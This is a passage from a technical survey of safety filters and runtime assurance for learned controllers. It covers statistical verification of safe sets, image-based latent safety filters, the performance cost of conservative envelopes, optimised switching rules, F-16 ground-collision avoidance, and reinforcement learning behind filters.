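Their earlier method accepted only sets with no failed simulations, so one badly learned state could force the threshold up and remove a large part of the envelope. For three cars with nine state variables in total, allowing a few failures increased the safe set from 56 to 81 per cent of the state space, while lowering the certified level from 99.999 to 99.974 per cent. The unsafe fraction grows by a factor of 26, so whether this is a good trade depends on the application.

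Retraining the network on the simulated outcomes can also enlarge the set that passes. For a rocket that must land while avoiding forbidden zones, no part of the original set passed at the 99.99 per cent level, but after retraining, a set covering 19 per cent of the state space passed.

Many papers call such a check conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out examples to decide how far to trust a model's output. Lin and Bansal prove that the common "split" version gives the same formula as theirs. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) points out that the usual conformal guarantee holds on average over many calibration sets, while the result for one particular set varies. Readers therefore need to check whether a paper reports this average or a bound that holds with a stated confidence. In the example with 3,000 samples,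 the average guarantee allows a failure probability of 1/3,001, or 0.03 per cent, which is a third of the bound that holds with 95 per cent confidence.

In *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, Tabbara (2025) applies conformal prediction to values from reinforcement learning, which may differ from the safety that the learned policy achieves at a given state. The paper also investigates filters that combine several independently trained networks.

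Errors in the simulator carry over to all these bounds. The bounds also cover only the disturbances that occurred in the simulations, and Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work.

### Why the sampled states may be the wrong ones

The bound of 0.1 per cent applies to states drawn at random from the candidate set, but a vehicle does not visit states at random. Suppose a network has learned the braking boundary correctly except at speeds between 19 and 20 m/s, where it accepts distances 1.5 metres too short. If the test samples uniformly over speeds up to 20 m/s and distances up to 100 metres, the doomed states make up 0.09 per cent of the accepted set. There is a 7 per cent chance that 3,000 samples miss them all, and the bound of 0.1 per cent holds whether or not they do.

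Suppose a learned controller approaches the obstacle at 19.5 m/s and keeps its speed until the monitor intervenes. The monitor takes over at 36.5 metres, but the vehicle needs 38 metres to stop. It therefore hits the obstacle at almost 4 m/s on every such trip, even though the monitor fails in only 0.09 per cent of states.

A reward for short travel times is enough to lead the controller to the monitor's mistakes, even if it does not search for them, because the reward favours late braking, which takes the system to the boundary. A least-restrictive monitor acts only at the boundary, where a small error in Ṽ changes the decision. If the controller trains with the monitor in place, it has more freedom wherever the monitor is too lenient, so training can favour those states.

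According to *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026), conformal guarantees require exchangeability, which means that the calibration examples and the new case could swap places without changing the probabilities. That condition fails here. The guarantee in *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) is explicitly for the distribution determined by the initial states and the policy that collected the data.

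One remedy is to sample complete trips of the learned controller with the monitor switched on. This gives a bound per trip, which is closer to what a user wants to know. But the bound holds only for that controller on that distribution of trips, so retraining the controller means sampling again. This remedy therefore loses the main attraction of a takeover monitor, a guarantee that does not depend on the learned controller.

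Deglurkar and colleagues instead choose samples near the boundary, where they expect most errors, and use the results to relearn the shape of the set. They tested this on a drone race with 12 state variables, calibrating slices with two to four of them. In situations that training had rarely covered, the learned value had irregular contours, so shifting the threshold worked less well than in familiar situations. Their method handled such slices better than threshold shifting did, and it balanced the two kinds of classification error better. But its statistical bound was weaker, allowing an error of about 10 per cent in two dimensions and 21 per cent in four. The best versions of Lin and Bansal's method, which used more samples, had a bound of 1.5 per cent or less.

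### Safety filters that work from camera images

Some failures are easy to recognise in a picture but hard to express as a distance. Nobody can easily write down a margin function for spilling sweets from an open bag, or equations for how the bag deforms. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learn both from data. Their latent safety filter has three learned parts:

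- A world model compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how this state changes after each command. It takes the place of the dynamics f.
- A classifier, trained on images labelled as safe or failed, gives a positive number for safe latent states and a negative one for failures. It takes the place of the margin l.
- A value network learns from the discounted safety backup, using trajectories that the world model predicts instead of real ones.

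At run time, the filter applies the least-restrictive rule to the latent state predicted under the proposed command. The safety controller is a learned policy.

The first test used a simulated car that moved at constant speed and had to avoid a round obstacle. This problem is small enough to compute the true answer on a grid. The filter, which received only images and the car's heading, wrongly classified 0.3 per cent of states as safe and 2.1 per cent as unsafe. For a network given the exact state and dynamics, the figures were 1.1 per cent and 0.8 per cent respectively. Both policies were then run from 250 states from which an exact controller could avoid the obstacle. The image-based policy avoided it in 240 cases and the policy with exact information in 246. Learning from images therefore performed only slightly worse here, though even the policy with exact information failed from four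 of these states.

In the second test, a simulated robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. It was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks. In one recorded failure, the blocks had fallen by step 28, but the value network's output already indicated at step 14 that they could no longer be kept from falling. The table shows the results of 50 runs for each method. SQRL is an earlier method that learns the probability of a failure and blocks commands above a chosen risk limit.

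| Method | Lifted safely | Red block fell | Not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.1 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, risk limit 0.05 | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The latent filter did not make the robot give up its task, which is its clearest advantage over SQRL with the stricter limit. The evidence that it prevents failures is more modest, with 10 failures instead of 18. A robot that knocks over a block in a fifth of its runs is not safe in the sense used in the earlier sections.

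The third test used a real robot arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model was trained on 1,300 recorded trajectories, including 150 demonstrations in which the bag spilled. An imitation-learned controller that lifted the bag by the wrong end spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 runs, and in 3 of those only one sweet fell out. A well-trained controller lost one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it.

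The same filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, whose bags are stiffer. With one kind, the filter began to intervene before the spill but could not prevent it. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the M&M's bags as similar to the Skittles bags, but that the world model's predictions did not carry over to how the M&M's bags move.

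Gaps in the training data can also make the filter too cautious. When the training data for the simulated car's world model contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could prevent failure. Missing examples of failure are more dangerous, because the filter can protect only against outcomes that the world model can predict. The backup also averages over the world model's random predictions, whereas a robust method would use the worst one.

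Nakamura and colleagues state that their implementation has no formal assurance, since the world model, the classifier and the value network can all be wrong. Sampling trajectories inside the world model would not provide that assurance, because the simulated M&M's bag would still behave like a Skittles bag. Only trials with the real arm can test the whole system, and they are slow. With four spills in 15 runs, the true spill rate could be as high as 51 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

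## What a cautious envelope costs in performance

Most of the methods described so far exclude part of the viability kernel to get a proof, a faster computation or a margin for error. How much performance this loses depends on the task as much as on the envelope, so a single figure for conservatism can be misleading.

### Ways to measure the cost

| Measure | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
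| Volume of the envelope | Share of the viability kernel inside the envelope | Whether the task needs the excluded states |
| Filter-inactive set | States in which the filter leaves the learned command unchanged | How often the plant visits those states |
| Share of time | Fraction of control steps in which the learned controller is in command | Whether the other steps were decisive |
| Size of the correction | Average or total ‖u − u_des‖ | What the correction does to the task |
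| Task reward | Reward earned with the filter switched on | Whether the filter or the learned controller caused a low score |
| Completion rate | Share of runs that reach the goal | Delay and discomfort on the way |

Comparing envelopes by volume is easy because it requires neither a task nor a learned controller, but ignoring these can produce the wrong ranking. Suppose a delivery vehicle drives at up to 12 m/s and must stop within 2 metres of a loading dock. One envelope uses the exact braking boundary, d ≥ v²/10, but excludes speeds above 15 m/s. Another allows speeds up to 20 m/s but adds a margin of 5 metres, d ≥ v²/10 + 5. For distances up to 100 metres and speeds up to 20 m/s, the first contains 80 per cent of the kernel and the second 94 per cent. The vehicle completes every delivery with the smaller envelope but none with the larger, which excludes the last 5 metres before the dock.

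The share of time that the nominal controller stays in command counts only the states the plant visits, but it treats them all as equally important. In Kim and colleagues' corridor task, shielding kept the nominal controller in command for 55 per cent of steps, yet the robot never reached its goal. The size of the correction has a similar weakness. A filter that permanently stops a robot in front of a round obstacle needs to make only a small correction at each step.

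Reward and completion rate are closer to what a user wants, but they need a fair baseline. A controller that ignores safety may get more reward than any safe controller could, so comparing reward with and without the filter can overstate how much caution reduces performance. The best safe controller is a fairer baseline, but researchers can compute it only for small problems.

### The vehicle with 50 metres of sight

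Suppose fog limits the vehicle's view to 50 metres, and a stationary obstacle could appear at the edge of that view at any moment. The vehicle must always be able to stop within 50 metres. If the safety controller brakes at b m/s², the highest permitted speed is

v = √(2 · b · 50).

Full braking at 5 m/s² allows a maximum speed of 22.4 m/s. If the safety controller brakes at only 3 m/s², the limit falls to 17.3 m/s, a loss of 23 per cent. The table compares this loss with the effect of other margins.

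| Assumption | Highest speed | Loss | Time for 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full braking, no errors | 22.4 m/s | | 447 s |
| Full braking, one decision every 0.1 s, steady speed | 21.9 m/s | 2% | 457 s |
| Comfortable braking at 4 m/s² | 20.0 m/s | 11% | 500 s |
| Measurement errors, latency and brakes at 4.5 m/s² | 19.0 m/s | 15% | 525 s |
| Gentle braking at 3 m/s² | 17.3 m/s | 23% | 577 s |

The fourth row includes all the errors used to calculate the earlier takeover distance of 54.6 metres. Together they lower the speed by less than the gentle manoeuvre does, so a designer who wants a faster vehicle should examine the safety controller before reducing the margins.

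The loss of speed from assuming gentle braking is 23 per cent at any range of sight, because the ratio of the two speeds is always √(3/5). But if the road has a speed limit of 15 m/s, none of the assumptions in the table reduces performance, because they exclude only states that a controller that keeps to the limit would never enter.

### Choosing the switching rule by optimisation

Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, treat the switching rule itself as something to optimise. At each step i, the rule picks an action aᵢ, which is either the untrusted controller or the safety controller. The problem is to

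maximise E[Σᵢ γⁱ r(xᵢ, aᵢ)] subject to P(the plant ever enters F) = 0,

where γ is a discount factor below 1. A reward r of 1 for every step under the untrusted controller, and 0 otherwise, maximises the use of that controller. The designer can also reward something else, such as low fuel consumption.

Miller and colleagues argue that common switching rules do not solve this problem. One rule switches only when the plant is predicted to enter the failure set under the untrusted controller. This can be too late, as in the earlier example of the vehicle that hit the obstacle at 17.6 m/s. Checking the prediction against the recoverable set instead makes the rule safe but not optimal. Their counterexample has two safe states, A and B. The safety controller keeps the plant at A but causes a failure from B. The untrusted controller moves the plant from A to B and then back to A. Because only A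 is recoverable, the untrusted controller never runs under this rule, although it could safely run all the time.

Like gatekeeper, the better rule in this example is safe only if the untrusted controller behaves as predicted, which here means returning the plant from B to A.

To find the best rule with ordinary reinforcement learning, Miller and colleagues replace the reward in failure states with the penalty

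p = −r_max / (γⁿ(1 − γ)),

where r_max is the largest reward for one step and n is the number of states. The total reward in any run is at most r_max/(1 − γ). In a deterministic plant, a fixed rule that ever leads to failure must do so in fewer than n steps, since otherwise a state would repeat and the plant would circle for ever without failing. Even after discounting, the penalty outweighs all the reward, so every unsafe rule of this kind has a negative total. Safe rules have a total of at least zero. If the best rule's total is not negative, that rule is therefore safe, and no other safe rule earns more.

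The proof requires an exactly optimal solution and a penalty that can be impractically large. With γ = 0.995, r_max = 1 and 10,000 states, the penalty is about 10²⁴. In experiments, Miller and colleagues replaced the number of states with the number of steps in an episode, usually 400, which gives a penalty of about 1,500. They trained a neural network to do the switching and chose the best-performing version among those that were safe in evaluation. The theorem does not cover an approximately optimal network, so the evidence for its safety comes from tests.

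The network was compared with two baselines. SimRTA simulates the untrusted controller, while ReachRTA over-approximates its reachable set. Both check the prediction against the failure set, except in the cruise-control task, where they check it against the recoverable set because a formula for that set exists. The untrusted controllers were conventional, not neural networks. The table gives the average share of time they were in control over 100 runs with random conditions.

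| Task | Learned switching rule | ReachRTA |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control behind another car | 65.3% | 19.5% |
| Following a leader in a plane | 56.6% | 7.4% |
| The same with an obstacle | 52.5% | 77.9% |
| Aircraft following a leader among obstacles | 89.0% | 48.1% |
| Four followers with an obstacle | 46.8% | 53.8% |

The learned rule gave the untrusted controller more time than the other method did in three tasks and less in two. Miller and colleagues conclude that training found a safe but not optimal rule in those two tasks. No run with either method ended in a violation, but the failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent.

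Further runs varied the starting conditions. In cruise control, SimRTA violated safety from two of three starts and ReachRTA from one. A correct recoverable set should rule out the ReachRTA violation if the car starts inside it, so either the car started outside the set or the set was computed incorrectly. The learned rule stayed safe, including from starts not used in training. It took 3 to 6 milliseconds per decision, while ReachRTA took 5 to 876.

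Part of the gain came from smaller margins. In the task of following a leader in a plane, the time to collision fell to 86 milliseconds under the learned rule, compared with 153 under ReachRTA. An unmodelled delay of 100 milliseconds, the latency assumed for the braking vehicle, would exceed the smaller margin.

A second version of the cruise-control experiment shows why maximizing use of the untrusted controller is a doubtful goal. This version rewarded staying in a zone behind the leading car. The resulting rule used the untrusted controller 5.6 per cent of the time instead of 65.3, but the average distance to the leading car was almost the same, 11.6 instead of 12.3, because the safety controller was itself good at following.

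### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

Needless intervention is more than a performance problem for Auto GCAS, the system that keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

This order makes sense because emergencies are rare and low flying is part of a fighter pilot's job. Suppose one low pass in 10,000 would end in a crash, and the system intervenes needlessly in 1 per cent of the others. It then interrupts about 100 safe passes for every aircraft it saves. A pull-up during an attack run spoils the attack, and pilots who expect such interruptions have a reason to switch the system off. The older F-16 system could only warn the pilot. In Fighter Sweep, a pilot recalls its nuisance alarms, false calls to pull up, and warnings that usually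 came late.

*F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) explains that Auto GCAS determines whether a crash is imminent by combining a digital terrain database with the aircraft's position and velocity. If so, the flight controls roll the aircraft upright and pull up, a manoeuvre that has to be strong because the takeover comes late.

The developers worked out what counts as a nuisance by using a recovery system that the pilot activates. Since 2010, according to Edwards Air Force Base, engineers have adjusted the trajectory predictions, automatic recoveries, altitude buffers and pilot interface to protect more states and reduce potential nuisances. These aims conflict if only the altitude buffer changes, because a larger buffer means earlier takeovers, but a more accurate trajectory prediction can help with both.

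The Air Force began to install the system in September 2014. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the first save came during a steep strafing attack, when the system acted "at the very last possible second". Popular Science describes two much higher takeovers, in which the pilots lost consciousness under high g-forces and their jets recovered automatically from about 2,600 and 4,000 feet above the ground. A faster dive needs more height to pull out, so a high takeover is not necessarily a cautious one.

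Counts of aircraft saved by Auto GCAS differ slightly, probably because they date from different times. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Credits AGCAS For Saving F-22s And Their Pilots* (2022) reports 12 F-16s and three F-22s. The laboratory also states that flying a controllable aircraft into the ground causes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities, and that the system can prevent 98 per cent of these.

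These tallies are good evidence that the system saves lives, but they exclude nuisance activations, so they do not measure how well it meets the requirement its designers ranked above recovery. The blended filter on the VISTA F-16 made the opposite compromise, intervening earlier but more gently.

### Does training behind a filter limit performance?

A controller trained without a filter may keep proposing commands that the filter overrides. If the filter is on during training, the controller can adapt to it. The envelope is the main factor in whether that controller performs worse than an equally safe one trained another way.

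Hsu and colleagues' theorem about the perfect filter covers the best possible controller, but not the one that training finds. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to the learning process. If the filter stays fixed, the learner can treat the plant and filter together as a single plant, so an algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges on the filtered one. A perfect filter passes every safe command, so it does not exclude any safe behaviour. A controller whose return (total discounted reward) is within ε of the best one behind the filter is therefore also within ε of the best return of any safe controller.

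One experiment compared two safety filters on a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a standard set of tasks. The car had to reach a goal among pillars or drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. The first filter simulated a learned backup policy until the car reached a known safe state, such as a standstill. It prevented every violation in five training runs on each task. The second relied on a neural network's estimate of safety and let some violations through, though fewer than in training without a filter. With either filter, the final return matched or exceeded that of the unfiltered learner. On the circle task, the learner with the first filter also improved faster, possibly because it wasted less experience hitting the wall.

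These results do not extend to a filter that is too strict. If the envelope is smaller than the viability kernel, the learner can do no better than the best controller that stays inside the envelope, however long it trains. Behind a filter that assumes braking at 3 m/s², the vehicle with 50 metres of sight will never learn to travel safely at 22 m/s. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect for a learned filter. Without a training term that discourages large changes to the command, the filter still works well, but control performance is weaker.

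Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) report results in *FAITH* for the double integrator, the vehicle between two walls. The reward is highest at two points beyond the walls, so the best safe controller drives up to a wall and stops there. Their method, also called FAITH, trains one network to estimate safety, another to correct unsafe commands and a third to earn reward through the filtered plant. They also trained controllers whose commands were filtered by an exact barrier function or by a simplified one that ignores the acceleration limit.

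| Controller | Return | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Best safe controller, from a formula | −219.37 | 100% |
| Trained behind the exact barrier function | −219.40 | 100% |
| Trained with FAITH | −220.64 | 100% |
| Trained behind the simplified barrier, cautious setting | −241.39 | 99.95% |
| Trained behind the simplified barrier, permissive setting | −187.46 | 0% |

The exact barrier barely lowered the return, which agrees with the theorem. The cautious one lowered it by 10 per cent, even though the controller had trained with it in place. The permissive one produced the highest return but no safe runs, so ranking the filters by reward alone would have put them in the wrong order.

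A learned controller can perform much better when it trains through the safety filter. On a version of the circle task, FAITH achieved an average return of 19.20, but only 8.96 when the controller did not train through the filter. Returns without this training varied widely between the three training runs. A new controller trained behind FAITH's finished filter reached 18.46, which suggests that designers can reuse a filter.

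The advantage was smaller on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to walk without entering protected areas. FAITH kept 97 per cent of the unfiltered return and raised the share of safe runs from 80.37 to 99.95 per cent. But a simplified barrier filter, added to a walking controller that had not trained with it, achieved almost the same return with 99.71 per cent safe runs. In 4,096 runs, that is about 2 failures with FAITH and 12 with the simplified filter. After a strong push, FAITH lowered the return by about a third compared with no filter, because the robot gave up its balance to fall away from the protected area. The robot was meant to prioritise avoiding that area, so this loss does not indicate excessive caution.

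### When corrections hide information from the learner

The convergence theorem doesn't cover how quickly or reliably a practical algorithm learns. Suppose the vehicle is exactly 40 metres from the obstacle at 20 m/s. The filter replaces every proposal with full braking, so proposals of −4 and +3 m/s² earn the same reward, and the learner gets no signal that −4 was nearly right. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*. In one of their examples, the learner's proposals never enter the safe set, and the nearest safe command is not the best one.

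A learned controller can be trained with a safety filter in two ways. The filter can be part of the environment, so that the learner sees only its effects, or it can be the last layer of the controller, so that the training algorithm computes how the filtered action changes with the proposed one. In the second way, the filter often returns the same action when the proposal changes, and the learning signal vanishes, although this way seems more informative. In experiments with a deterministic policy, the first way was clearly better on three of four tasks. Errors in the learner's estimate of future reward can even help, because they leave some slope where the exact values would be flat.

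A common remedy is to subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to ‖u − u_safe‖², where u is the command the learner proposes and u_safe is the command the filter applies. With a stochastic policy, this clearly improved performance on a pendulum and a quadrotor, helped slightly in an energy-management task, and slightly worsened performance in a navigation task where the shortest route passes close to obstacles. Too large a penalty could also considerably reduce performance on the pendulum. Because the penalty trains the learner to stay away from the boundary, it can bring back the caution that a permissive envelope was meant to avoid.

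### Adaptation and dependence

A learner that never experiences the consequences of unsafe commands may come to rely on the filter. For *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 agents with different filters, reward schemes and learning algorithms, using ten random seeds. They tested the agents with and without the filter and concluded that training with one "always runs the risk of forming dependence". They also tried to replicate earlier studies that claimed gains from safe training methods. Almost all the gains disappeared once they gave every method the same starting conditions and equally careful tuning.

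In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a policy chooses both a command and how long to hold it. The filter allowed longer intervals between commands, so the policy needed 1.27 to 1.84 times fewer control steps per episode than without it. But when the interval was fixed on a pendulum task, the filter intervened on 80.6 per cent of steps. The plant still performed its task under the fallback, but the trained policy contributed little.

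Dependence on the filter matters little if the same filter stays in place and works correctly during operation. It becomes dangerous if someone removes the filter, loosens it or replaces it with one that makes different mistakes. Penalizing a network for its own unrecoverable commands, as Phan and colleagues do, may reduce the dependence.

In some tasks, excessive caution directly hurts performance. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, trained four-legged robots for a game in which each tries to cross the other's touchdown line. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision, but an overly timid robot is as easy to exploit as a reckless one. The researchers first trained a filter against a hostile opponent, then trained the playing strategy with that filter in place and kept the same filter for the matches. In simulation, this approach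 beat eight other safe-learning methods. They also prove that perfect filters do not make the best strategies exploitable if both players restrict themselves to safe moves. The proof does not cover an opponent willing to cause a collision.

Training a real robot also takes labor, because somebody has to return it to its starting position after each attempt. In *Back to Base*, Begzadic, Shinde and colleagues (2025) use a filter that keeps the robot safe and returns it to a target region, such as a charging station, by a set time. They compute a reach-avoid value function, which shows whether the robot can still reach the target in time without entering the failure set. The filter changes the learner's command only as much as needed to meet these two requirements.

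The return deadline makes the envelope smaller than safety alone would. A robot with a top speed of 1 m/s that must be back at its charger within 60 seconds can go at most 30 metres away, even if the whole building is safe. In return, training can continue without a person resetting the robot. Begzadic and colleagues demonstrated the method by training a controller to swing up a pole on a cart. Whether the saved labour outweighs the lost exploration depends on the task. The robot in this example could not learn a task that requires practice 40 metres from its charger.
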